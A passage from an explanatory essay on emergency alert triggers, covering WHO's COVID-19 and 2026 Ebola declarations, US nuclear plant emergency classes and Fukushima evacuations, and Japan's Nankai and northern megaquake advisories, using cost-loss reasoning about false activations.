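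In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with a simpler scale and advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments. It later developed a separate method for rating severity.

### The declaration for COVID-19

In January 2020, the strongest legal alert WHO could issue was a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened an emergency committee on COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January. Its members were almost evenly divided over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Several thought it was too early because there were only a few cases outside China and none had yet led to sustained spread. Tedros had the power to declare an emergency anyway but did not use it after the meeting.

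The committee met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which Tedros made that day. Confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to 7,800, and the virus had begun passing between people in several other countries. The crude case fatality ratio had fallen slightly, from 2.9% to 2.2%. So the committee changed its mind because the virus had spread, and spread had also determined WHO's phases in 2009. The severity forecast was hardly any better than it had been a week earlier.

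An independent panel requested by WHO's member states and led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January. A week's delay matters because an epidemic growing at 14% a day, the rate that Verity and colleagues took from early data in China, becomes about 2.7 times larger in that time. But an earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had responded to it, and the panel found that most waited to see what would happen. It called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments acted only around 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations.

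These criticisms concern different failures. WHO should lower its threshold if the declaration came too late, but doing so could make things worse if governments ignored the declaration, because WHO would then declare emergencies more often and for smaller outbreaks. The evidence is stronger that governments ignored it, since they had about six weeks between the declaration and the March announcement, and far more time was lost in those weeks than in January.

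On 23 January the emergency committee could only recommend for or against declaring an emergency, and it asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A member who thought there was a 20% chance of a global epidemic could not express that in the recommendation. An intermediate level would have allowed a graded activation, in which countries expanded testing and checked their stocks of protective equipment while they waited for better data.

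WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023. WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* calls the 2020 declaration the highest alarm available under international law "at the time", because member states have since added a higher one.

### Who declares an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must assess unusual outbreaks on its territory. If an outbreak may amount to an international emergency, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. The assessment asks four questions: whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. The country must notify WHO if the answer to any two is yes. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require notification. WHO can also act on reports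 from other sources. If it asks the country to verify them, the country must send an initial reply within 24 hours.

An event is a public health emergency of international concern if it is extraordinary, poses a risk to other countries through international spread of disease, and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The Director-General can act on a forecast because the definition includes the words "risk" and "potentially". It includes no fatality rate or number of cases.

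The Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected country. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the emergency committee gives its views on whether the event qualifies. Its advice isn't binding, and its influence depends on who the Director-General is and how they interpret a split among its members. Tedros waited when the committee was divided over COVID-19, but in July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox even though most members opposed it.

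A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, which countries may ignore, and draws attention and money. It gives WHO no power to close a border or order a lockdown, so a false activation does little direct harm. But countries often respond by restricting trade and travel with the place that reported the outbreak. This gives governments a reason to play down outbreaks, and WHO depends on them for early information.

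### The pandemic emergency level

On 1 June 2024 member states agreed to add a "pandemic emergency" to the Regulations as the highest level of alert. The Director-General declares it through the same procedure. It must already be a public health emergency of international concern, caused by a communicable disease, and meet four further conditions:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at "high risk" of doing so.
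- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

This wording permits activation on a forecast. A disease could qualify before it had filled any hospital outside the country where it began, if the Director-General thought the first three harms highly likely. The new level also corrects the main fault of the 2009 phases, under which spread alone was enough. A mild virus that reached every continent without straining hospitals wouldn't qualify. Disruption is a less reliable sign of severity than strain on hospitals, because frightened governments can cause it by closing schools and airports.

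The Regulations don't define "high risk" numerically. Like "likely" in Australia's emergency law, the term could require a probability far above the threshold the cost-loss rule would suggest for the worst diseases. But a Director-General could argue that risk combines probability with severity, so even a modest chance of a sufficiently harmful outcome counts as high risk. The Regulations don't specify which interpretation applies.

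Member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a level below the existing emergency for outbreaks that needed WHO's advice but didn't qualify as emergencies. The emergency committee had asked for something similar in January 2020. Governments instead added a level above the emergency that many of them had ignored. The new level may help if governments respond to the word "pandemic", as they did in March 2020, but it doesn't help in the early weeks of an outbreak, when the threat is still uncertain.

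The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, though not everywhere. Eleven countries rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven rejected them because their parliaments must first approve new obligations, and these countries are expected to withdraw the rejection once that happens. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected for political reasons, mainly that the rules interfere with national sovereignty. The amendments took effect a year later for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier change to the timetable. It is unclear what a pandemic emergency would mean for countries that haven't accepted that alert level.

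### Ebola in 2026

An early test of the new level came in May 2026, with an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo caused by Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May, before his committee had met, Tedros declared an international emergency but determined that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The committee met two days later and agreed on both points, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

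WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that laboratories had by then confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, alongside 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that doctors were missing many infections. Two infected travellers with no apparent link had also turned up in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, within a day. Epidemiologists can use such cases to estimate the size of a hidden outbreak. For example, if one infected person in 500 travels to Kampala, two cases there suggest about 1,000 infections at the source. WHO concluded that the outbreak was potentially much larger than reported.

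The forecast was right. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. The crude case fatality was 48.9%, but both errors described above could affect it. Some living patients will still die, which would raise it. Of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, so doctors are evidently finding many patients late or only after death. They may also be missing others who recover at home, and counting those patients would lower the rate.

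On 18 November Tedros kept the international emergency in force. WHO had apparently not declared a pandemic emergency by then, for Ebola or any other disease. Ebola is far deadlier than COVID-19, but it has not spread widely in several countries. When the committee met in August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By November, Kenya and Nigeria were counting down the 42 days needed to declare their outbreaks over.

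Early activation didn't contain the epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The response has expanded a great deal since May, but WHO still considers it too small and says rising insecurity is the greatest obstacle to its work there.

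## Nuclear plant emergencies declared on plant condition

WHO's emergency declarations responded to infections that had already happened. Nuclear plant operators can monitor the source of the danger directly, and American rules require them to declare an emergency when the reactor is losing its protection, even if no radioactive material has escaped. They don't have to forecast a radiation dose first. Japan had planned to base evacuations on such forecasts, but its computers couldn't produce them when the Fukushima Daiichi plant lost power in 2011.

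### Four classes of emergency

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recognises four classes of emergency at power plants. The table combines the descriptions in the NRC's *Emergency Classification* with dose levels from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), the industry's guide to applying the classes.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Dose beyond the site that also triggers it | Response |
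|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining | None | Staff prepare and notify the authorities |
| Alert | Safety has, or may have, declined substantially | 10 millirem | Emergency staff stand ready |
| Site area emergency | Major failure, actual or likely, of functions that protect the public | 100 millirem | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out and evacuation staff take up their posts |
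| General emergency | Serious damage to the reactor core has begun or is imminent | 1,000 millirem | Authorities begin protective actions planned in advance |

The Environmental Protection Agency advises authorities to consider evacuation or shelter at a projected dose of 1,000 millirem (10 millisieverts), roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. A plant can declare an alert at 1% of that dose.

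A general emergency requires "actual or imminent substantial core degradation or melting", with the potential for the containment building to fail. The word "imminent" allows operators to declare one before the fuel is damaged. According to the NRC's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness*, revised in 2011, the scheme is "designed to be anticipatory", and operators should declare a general emergency before a release could begin.

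### Readings that oblige a declaration

Each plant translates the four classes into emergency action levels, which are thresholds staff can observe, such as a temperature, a water level or a set time without electricity. Once operators have indications that the plant has crossed one, they have 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare the emergency. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns that these 15 minutes are not a grace period for repairs, although operators needn't declare an emergency if they fix the fault before they finish the assessment.

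Many of the levels concern three barriers between the fuel and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The plant declares an alert if either of the first two is lost or potentially lost, a site area emergency if any two of the three are lost or potentially lost, and a general emergency if two are lost and the third is lost or potentially lost.

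The emergency director, at first usually the senior person on shift, can also use judgement to declare an emergency if crossing a threshold seems imminent or if an unforeseen event fits the definition of a class. But unlike the Secretary of Homeland Security before Katrina, the director must declare an emergency once a reading crosses a threshold. The scheme works less well when several lesser faults happen together, because two alerts count as only one unless a barrier rule or the director's judgement raises the class.

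The NRC endorsed the sixth revision of the industry's guide in 2013 (*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Review and Endorsement of NEI 99-01, Revision 6*). The Nuclear Energy Institute has since produced a seventh (2024).

### From a power failure to an evacuation

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid at 2:00 a.m. and its backup generators fail to start. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel still gives off heat. A steam-driven pump keeps water flowing, and batteries keep the gauges working.

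By 2:15 the plant has been without alternating current for 15 minutes, and the shift manager declares a site area emergency. According to its safety analysis, the plant can cope without alternating current for four hours. At 3:00, engineers conclude that they probably can't restore the supply in that time. Their conclusion immediately triggers a general emergency, although all three barriers are still intact. Under the guide, operators should not delay the declaration for repairs that are unlikely to work.

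If operators had to wait for the barriers to fail, they would lose much of the lead time. The pump would eventually stop and the water around the fuel would boil away. When the temperature measured above the core reaches about 700°F, the cladding counts as potentially lost, and at about 1,200°F it counts as lost. A leak that required emergency injection of water would mean the loss of the second barrier. If the procedure for restoring cooling then did not work within 15 minutes, the containment would count as potentially lost. The plant would reach a general emergency only at that point, which could be hours after 3:00.

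Once operators declare a general emergency, they have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities, and the notification should include a recommendation to evacuate or shelter. The NRC doesn't want operators to delay the notification by consulting those authorities, who should have agreed to the procedure beforehand. The authorities then decide what to do, because the NRC makes the operator responsible for the site, and state, local and tribal governments responsible for protecting the public.

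If the roads are usable and traffic control is in place, the standard recommendation is to evacuate everyone within two miles and shelter people up to five miles downwind. Everyone else in the ten-mile planning zone should monitor the news and prepare. Once 90% of the people within two miles have had time to leave, the people sheltering downwind should evacuate too, unless operators have brought the reactor under control.

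This graded activation keeps the early evacuation small. A circle with a two-mile radius covers about 13 square miles, and three downwind compass sectors, out to five miles, add about 12. The first two stages would therefore clear only 8% of the full ten-mile zone, which covers 314 square miles. Keeping the evacuation small matters because people who leave without being told to can block the roads for those in most danger, as they did in Houston before Hurricane Rita.

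Planners use different rules if the core has lost cooling and the containment has already failed, because a large release could come in about an hour. People within two miles should leave only if 90% of them can get out within two hours, and people two to five miles downwind only if 90% can get out within three hours. Otherwise they should shelter until the plume has passed, since a car in a traffic jam gives little protection from radiation.

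The operator can end the general emergency after wide consultation, but the authorities decide when people can go home.

### Why planners distrust dose projections

It might seem better to calculate who will receive a dangerous dose and move only those people. A simplified projection multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{dose} = \text{amount released} \times \text{share reaching a given place} \times \text{dose per unit of exposure}$$

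Projected radiation doses depend on how much radioactive material escapes, which substances it contains, and how the weather spreads it. Nobody can measure the amount before a release, so it has to be estimated. If that estimate is ten times too high, every dose on the map will be ten times too high as well.

In *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness*, an earlier version of the NRC's guidance, Congel, Kantor and colleagues (1996) recommended acting on plant condition mainly because operators can't predict with certainty, after severe core damage, whether a release will occur, how large it will be, or how long it will last. In a major release, most buildings near the plant wouldn't protect people well enough, and contaminated ground could give people a significant dose within hours. Under the 1980 guidance, authorities were to shelter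 people near the plant first while they considered evacuation. The 1996 version recommended promptly evacuating the area within two miles of the plant and up to five miles downwind, and the 2011 revision introduced the stages.

The timing of a release matters as much as its quantity. Suppose that over 24 hours the wind blows towards village A for 18 hours and towards village B for six. A projection that assumes a steady release will give A three times B's dose. Even with a perfect weather forecast, this projection will be wrong if 90% of the material escapes during the six hours when the wind is blowing towards B, because B will then receive nine times A's dose.

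A correct measurement can mislead people who expect a particular result. Two days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, NRC staff in Washington calculated that a possible release might produce 1,200 millirem an hour at ground level. Moments later they heard that a helicopter crew had measured 1,200. The crew had taken the reading directly above the plant's vent, where levels are far higher than on the ground, but the matching numbers helped persuade the staff to recommend an evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area.

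American planners still use dose projections, but mainly to extend protective actions already under way. The case for extending them is strongest when field teams confirm readings taken at the point of release, though the NRC advises operators not to wait unduly for that confirmation. A projected dose above the limit can also trigger a general emergency when the condition of the barriers alone would not.

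### Fukushima and the missing release data

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and destroyed most of its electricity supply. Three reactor cores melted over the following days. Under Japanese law, plant condition could already trigger an emergency. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in its 2015 report on the accident that national plans called for officials to choose protective actions using dose projections made during the emergency. These were to come from SPEEDI, a government computer system that predicted how radioactive material would spread.

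SPEEDI needed an estimate of the release, which another system was supposed to derive from plant data. The power failure cut off those data, so technicians ran SPEEDI with an assumed release of one unit an hour. The maps showed which way a plume would travel and which places would receive relatively more of it, but not when a release would happen or whether anyone would receive a dangerous dose.

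Officials therefore drew circles around the plant, based on what they knew of its condition and what they feared might happen next.

| Date, 2011 | Event or order |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 3:37 p.m. | The largest tsunami wave reaches the plant |
| 11 March, 7:03 p.m. | Prime Minister Naoto Kan declares a nuclear emergency |
| 11 March, 8:50 p.m. | Fukushima Prefecture orders evacuation within 2 km |
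| 11 March, 9:23 p.m. | The national government orders evacuation within 3 km and shelter to 10 km |
| 12 March, 5:44 a.m. | Evacuation zone extended to 10 km |
| 12 March, 3:36 p.m. | Hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 |
| 12 March, 6:25 p.m. | Evacuation zone extended to 20 km |
| 15 March, 11:00 a.m. | Shelter order for people 20 to 30 km away |
| 22 April | Planned evacuation of contaminated areas beyond 20 km, mainly to the northwest |

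The Nuclear Energy Institute added a trigger to its guide because of this accident. Losing all alternating current and all vital battery power for 15 minutes is now a general emergency. Unit 1 lost both within minutes of the wave. Under this rule, which was written with hindsight, its operators would have declared a general emergency by about 4:00 p.m., more than five hours before the national government's first evacuation order. When that order came, only about 20% of residents in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident, according to a commission appointed by Japan's parliament.

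The worst contamination on land came mainly on 15 March, when the wind carried a plume northwest and rain and snow brought it down. Some residents of Namie had fled northwest to the Tsushima district, which was in the plume's path. SPEEDI's maps had reached several agencies, but not Kan. The government first published one on 23 March, and people in Namie were furious.

The two official inquiries, which both reported in July 2012, disagreed about how useful the maps could have been. The government's investigation committee thought that, even without release data, the maps could have helped towns choose when and in which direction to leave. The Diet's commission concluded that the maps weren't reliable enough to set the first evacuation zones, and criticised the authorities for depending on a system that would fail if plant data were lost.

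These findings are compatible. Kan couldn't have used a unit-release map to decide whether to evacuate out to 3 km or 20 km, but once people had to leave, officials could have used one to warn them against routes or shelters likely to be downwind. The warning might still have been wrong, because the wind turned several times on 15 March and nobody knew which hours would matter. In 2014 Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority decided not to use SPEEDI for evacuation decisions, arguing that a mistaken projection could increase people's exposure. Some governors objected, and in 2016 the government allowed prefectures to use projections on their own responsibility.

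American officials made a more alarming estimate. The *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors*, from the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, notes that the NRC's chairman advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave. That area is 25 times the size of the ten-mile zone used in the United States, and the group took the advice as evidence that American zones are too small. But the chairman had also told Congress that a pool of used fuel at Unit 4 had run dry, when the pools had kept enough water to prevent the fuel from overheating. The advice is therefore poor evidence of how far a real plume would have been dangerous.

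### The deaths from evacuation

Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, not counting people the earthquake and tsunami killed directly. Most of the 2,300 were elderly. Some had lost their homes to the tsunami, and many died months or years later, so the figure overstates how many deaths the evacuation orders caused.

The early deaths among patients are easier to attribute to the evacuation. The Diet's commission counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among people moved from hospitals and care homes within 20 km of the plant. Some patients from Futaba Hospital spent more than ten hours on a bus, without proper medical care, before reaching a school gymnasium. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied five nursing homes in nearby Minamisoma and found that residents' mortality was about 2.7 times higher after evacuation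 than before. The increase varied widely between homes, and they attributed much of this variation to differences in preparation and care.

Estimates of the radiation deaths avoided are much smaller. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson (2012) estimated no more than 245. Michio Murakami and colleagues (2015) compared the risks for residents and staff of three nursing homes. They estimated that rapid evacuation shortened their lives by a total of about 11,000 days, compared with about 5,800 days if they had stayed and each received 100 millisieverts.

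The cost-loss rule shows why evacuation decisions should treat hospital patients separately. Suppose that a hurried evacuation would kill 10 of a hospital's 100 patients. If they stayed and received 100 millisieverts each, the standard risk estimate implies about 0.5 additional cancer deaths, and probably fewer if the patients were very old. The threshold probability is 10 divided by 0.5, or 2,000%, so evacuation isn't worthwhile even if the release is certain. If the dose from staying would kill half of them within weeks, the threshold would be 20%.

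Ian Waddington and colleagues (2017) weighed the life expectancy gained by relocation against its cost and concluded that relocating the population around Fukushima was unjustified. The main objection is that they judged the decision by doses nobody could have known in advance. Around 80% of the airborne release went out over the Pacific, largely because of the wind. In late March 2011, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission prepared a worst-case scenario for Prime Minister Naoto Kan in which people as far as 170 km away might have had to move.

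That reply justifies the first evacuation orders, which officials gave when they couldn't rule out a far larger release. It doesn't justify moving frail patients without doctors, or keeping healthy people away for years after surveys had mapped the contamination. Sheltering was also dangerous. Between 20 and 30 km from the plant, drivers stopped making deliveries and many hospital staff left, so some institutions moved their patients for lack of food, medicine or carers.

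### How often operators declare emergencies

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, American plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, when the country had about 100 operating reactors. The most recent site area emergency the group found was in February 2006, at the LaSalle plant in Illinois, where workers couldn't at first verify that three control rods had gone fully into the core after an automatic shutdown. The only general emergency at an American power plant was at Three Mile Island, before the present scheme existed.

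No published count appears to exist of declarations later judged unnecessary, although operators can retract a declaration. The NRC reports that none of the site area emergencies since 1980 required precautionary action for the public. All of them were false activations if judged by public harm, but a site area emergency is mainly meant to get people to their posts, which takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if a major accident rarely follows.

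If staff discover that a plant crossed an emergency threshold without anyone declaring an emergency, and the condition has since ended, they must report it to the NRC within an hour of the discovery, but they don't declare an emergency retrospectively.

### International guidance

The IAEA's main safety requirements for emergencies, *General Safety Requirements Part 7* (2015), also call for action on plant condition. Governments must designate a zone close to a large reactor where people take protective action as soon as the operator declares a general emergency, before any significant release. IAEA advice from 2013 suggests a radius of 3 to 5 km for the largest plants, with a second zone out to 15 to 30 km where authorities prepare to act quickly. Part 7 also requires protective actions to do more good than harm, which rules out moving patients without a plan for their care.

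Japan has adopted a similar system. In a general emergency, people within about 5 km evacuate and those up to about 30 km shelter. After a release, measured radiation determines who else must leave. People who need more time to evacuate start one emergency class earlier, and those who might not survive the journey can stay in buildings with radiation protection.

### What the design depends on

Triggers like these require a good understanding of how the condition of the source leads to harm. Engineers know that fuel without cooling will overheat, and roughly how long that takes. They know less about how a containment building behaves after a core melts, so the American scheme doesn't let operators hold off declaring a general emergency merely because the building is still intact. This knowledge comes from decades of experiments and accident studies. Anyone setting triggers for a newer hazard,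 as with capability thresholds for AI models, has far less of it.

The instruments must also be hard to misread. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but operators took the unlit light to mean that it had closed. A gauge also suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, and the plant declared a general emergency almost three and a half hours after the accident began. At Fukushima, a gauge on Unit 1 showed water above the fuel on the first evening, but later analysis indicated that the fuel had already been exposed for hours.

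The Nuclear Energy Institute's guide tells operators to verify a reading before acting on it, for example by checking a second instrument, but quickly enough to declare an emergency on time. If operators of a Fukushima-type reactor can't determine the water level, the guide requires them to treat the cladding as potentially lost and the cooling system as lost, which is enough for a site area emergency.

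## Japan's megaquake advisories

Nuclear operators can often see that a reactor is losing its protection before anyone is hurt, but seismologists can't see that a fault is about to break. The Japanese government still has a plan for activating precautions when one large earthquake makes a far larger one, a megaquake, more likely. Officials tell the public that the megaquake probably won't happen, and they stop asking for special precautions after a week.

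### The Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough is a trench off Japan's Pacific coast, running from near Shizuoka, southwest of Tokyo, to the island of Kyushu. One tectonic plate slides beneath another there, and every century or two the boundary between them breaks in an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The last two struck in 1944 and 1946.

In 2013 the government estimated that the worst case, an earthquake of about magnitude 9, would kill up to 323,000 people, destroy 2.4 million buildings and cost 214 trillion yen. It aimed to cut the deaths by 80% within ten years. Its March 2025 estimate was still 298,000 deaths, only 8% lower, and the projected economic loss had risen to about 292 trillion yen. Nobuo Fukuwa, an engineer who helped design the advisories, blames slow progress by households and companies, for example in strengthening houses. His account appears in *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから*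 (2026), a collection of papers from the Seismological Society of Japan.

Until September 2025 the government put the chance of a Nankai earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 within 30 years at about 80%. Its Earthquake Research Committee then replaced the figure with two ranges, 60% to 90% or more from one model and 20% to 50% from another. The committee found no scientific reason to prefer either model, but thought planners should emphasise the higher range. If the risk is the same every week, an 80% chance over 30 years is about 0.1% a week.

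### Two levels of alert

A 1978 Japanese law assumed that seismologists would detect signs of an earthquake at the eastern end of the Nankai Trough early enough for the government to issue a warning. In 2017 a government working group concluded that no established method could make such a firm prediction.

Seismologists could still say that one earthquake sometimes follows another. The Nankai Trough is known to have ruptured at least nine times, and on at least four of those occasions one half broke first and the other followed within a few years. In 1854 the gap was about 30 hours. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan on 9 March 2011, two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that flooded Fukushima Daiichi. The government didn't issue an advisory after the first earthquake because it had no scheme for doing so.

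The Nankai scheme, which took its present form in 2019, has fixed triggers:

| Notice | Trigger | What the government asks for | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | Preliminary magnitude of 6.8 or more, or signs of unusual slow slip between the plates | An expert panel meets | Until the panel reports |
| Advisory | Magnitude 7.0 or more in the monitored area, or confirmed unusual slip | People check their preparations, stay ready to flee and otherwise carry on as normal | One week after an earthquake; after slip, roughly as long as the slip lasted |
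| Warning | Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | People who couldn't outrun a tsunami leave in advance | One week, then a second week of advisory measures |

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issues the notices. The panel determines the earthquake's size and location, but it doesn't decide whether the public can tolerate a false activation. This leaves much less room for hesitation than the American catastrophe plan did before Katrina.

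The preset end date is based more on what people can tolerate than on seismic risk. Fukuwa explains that planners chose a week because a longer evacuation would put too much strain on evacuees and society. The government's request for special precautions then ends, but JMA never announces that the danger is over, because a megaquake remains possible.

### The first advisory

At 4:42 p.m. on 8 August 2024, an earthquake struck off Miyazaki, at the southwestern edge of the area where planners expect a Nankai megaquake. The panel met at 5:30. It compared several estimates of the earthquake's size and settled on a magnitude of 7.0, exactly the threshold. JMA issued the advisory at 7:15.

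The forecast relied on a worldwide catalogue of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more between 1904 and 2014. Six of them were followed within seven days by an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or more within 50 km. That is a rate of 0.42%, or about one in 240, roughly four times the ordinary weekly risk. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.9%. The panel's chairman, Naoshi Hirata, told reporters that the chance was about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*.

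Ministers asked people to carry on with their summer holidays, but many didn't. 時事通信's *南海トラフ情報、発信検証へ 政府「過剰反応招いた」* (2024), a report from the Jiji news agency, describes unusually high numbers of hotel cancellations in at least six prefectures, panic buying, and slowed or cancelled trains. Some resorts closed their beaches. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a foreign trip at the last moment, which some officials thought had undermined his advice to travel as planned. The city of Tokushima held its Awa Odori dance festival, which draws more than a million people, with added safety measures. The government doesn't appear to have published a total for the business lost that week.

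Surveys found that few people had understood the scheme beforehand. In Tokushima Prefecture, 24% of respondents already knew of the notices, 55% first heard of them that August, and 37% thought that a major earthquake was going to happen. Naoya Sekiya's survey of the wider region found that few residents had followed government recommendations such as fixing furniture to walls or checking supplies. Another survey found that many people had checked their evacuation routes, though those who reviewed their preparations tended to be people who were already careful. The public cancelled holidays that ministers wanted them to take but neglected precautions at home.

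A survey of care homes in areas at risk from a tsunami suggests that many of the people least able to flee would stay put even if the government issued a warning, the higher level of alert, and asked them to leave. Fewer than a quarter of the homes contacted replied. Of the 96 that did, 83 had seen no need to evacuate under the advisory, which was consistent with its advice, and another seven had wanted to evacuate but couldn't. Sixty-four said they wouldn't or couldn't leave in advance under a warning, mainly because residents were hard to move, might fall ill, or would have nowhere to receive care. Staff have good reason to hesitate, because some patients moved from hospitals near Fukushima died.

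The week ended without a megaquake. At 5 p.m. on 15 August, the first full hour after the 168 hours were up, the government stopped asking for special precautions, and slowed bullet trains returned to normal speed. With a preset end date, officials do not have to argue that it is safe to stop, though the risk fades gradually. Morgan Page of the US Geological Survey told Science News that the short-term risk falls with each day without another earthquake.

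### What a small probability can justify

The cost-loss rule helps explain why the government asks for such different actions at the two levels. Suppose that five million people live where a tsunami could reach them, and that moving them inland costs 10,000 yen per person per day, or 350 billion yen for a week. Suppose also that evacuating them would save 50,000 lives in a typical megaquake, and that the government values each life at 200 million yen. The avoidable loss is 10 trillion yen, so the threshold for a mass evacuation is a 3.5% chance of a megaquake that week.

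The probability in August 2024 was 0.42%, far too low to justify the mass evacuation in this example. A warning requires a more dangerous event, an earthquake of about magnitude 8. Of 103 earthquakes of about that size in the worldwide records, seven (about 7%) were followed within a week by another of similar size or larger. At that probability, even the mass evacuation would be worthwhile, and the actual plan costs less because it moves only people who couldn't escape in time.

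The example uses 50,000 lives, far fewer than the 298,000 deaths in the official worst case, because the catalogue behind the 0.42% figure counts every following earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or more. Most of these would do much less damage than one of magnitude 9. Anyone who multiplied 0.42% by 298,000 would be treating the worst case as the forecast, a mistake a British minister might also make with a reasonable worst-case scenario.

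Suppose that checking evacuation routes and keeping shoes and a torch by the bed would save 5,000 lives if the megaquake came. Saving those lives would be worth 1 trillion yen, so at a probability of 0.42% the expected benefit is about 4 billion yen. Spread over five million people, that is about 800 yen each, which easily justifies a few minutes' attention. The benefit can also last beyond the week of the advisory, since furniture fixed to a wall stays fixed.

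But people also take precautions that nobody asked for, such as cancelling holidays and closing beaches. If these cost 100 billion yen and saved no additional lives, the threshold for issuing the advisory would rise to about 10%. The true cost would be lower than the resorts' losses, because some tourists spent their money elsewhere, but cheap measures can still lead to an expensive response if the public misreads them. Yoshinari Hayashi, a disaster researcher at Kansai University, says that, more generally, measures that do no harm in a false alarm usually do little to reduce damage, and those that would reduce it greatly are usually disruptive.

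The government reviewed the episode in December 2024 and decided to explain the notices better in advance, give clearer instructions during an advisory, and help local governments and companies plan their own responses. JMA and the Cabinet Office now hold joint press conferences, and in 2025 the government revised its guidelines for residents and businesses. It left the magnitude thresholds and the boundaries of the monitored area for longer-term study.

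### The northern coast

Since December 2022 Japan has had a parallel scheme for the Pacific coast from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo. It has only one level, which an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more can trigger, and the government doesn't ask anyone to evacuate in advance. マイナビニュース's *三陸沖M7.7の地震で「後発地震注意情報」 1週間、巨大地震に警戒* (2026) reports that, in the official worst cases, a magnitude 9 earthquake on a winter night would kill about 199,000 people if the Japan Trench ruptured and 100,000 if the Chishima Trench, further north, ruptured. The government thinks measures such as prompt evacuation could prevent about 80% of these deaths.

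JMA issued the first northern advisory at 2 a.m. on 9 December 2025, less than three hours after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked people to continue their social and economic activities while preparing to evacuate immediately if another earthquake struck. Officials said residents and local governments reacted calmly, according to The Independent. The advisory ended a week later with no megaquake.

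On 20 April 2026 an earthquake of magnitude 7.7 off the Sanriku coast led to a second advisory, covering 182 municipalities. AP's *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026) reports that officials put the chance of a megaquake in the following week at 1%, compared with 0.1% in normal times. Giving both numbers helps people see that an event can become ten times more likely and still be very unlikely. This advisory also ended after a week without a megaquake.

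The city of Rikuzentakata, which the 2011 tsunami devastated, surveyed its residents after both advisories. According to a local newspaper report, *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (菅野, 2026), the share who had already heard of the advisories rose from 39% to 58%, and 90% thought they were necessary. But 31% had done nothing in response to the second one, and only six people used the shelter that the city opened on the first night. The head of the city's disaster office expects people to get used to these alerts, and he is watching whether they make a habit of checking their supplies or come to assume that they needn't do anything.

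All three advisories so far have been false activations, but three cases provide almost no evidence about the quality of the forecasts. If the probabilities of a megaquake were 0.42%, 1% and 1%, there was about a 98% chance that all three advisories would pass without one. Officials would need hundreds of advisories to test such figures.

### Is the probability right?

Katsuhiko Ishibashi, the seismologist whose 1976 warning of an earthquake in Suruga Bay led to the old prediction scheme, wants the government to abolish the Nankai notices. He objects to treating 1,437 earthquakes from around the world as interchangeable. The six pairs include sequences in the Kuril Islands in 1963 and near Vanuatu in 2009, which had their own geological causes, and he sees no reason to assume that earthquakes off Miyazaki follow the same pattern. He also doubts that the expected rupture area extends as far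 southwest as the August earthquake.

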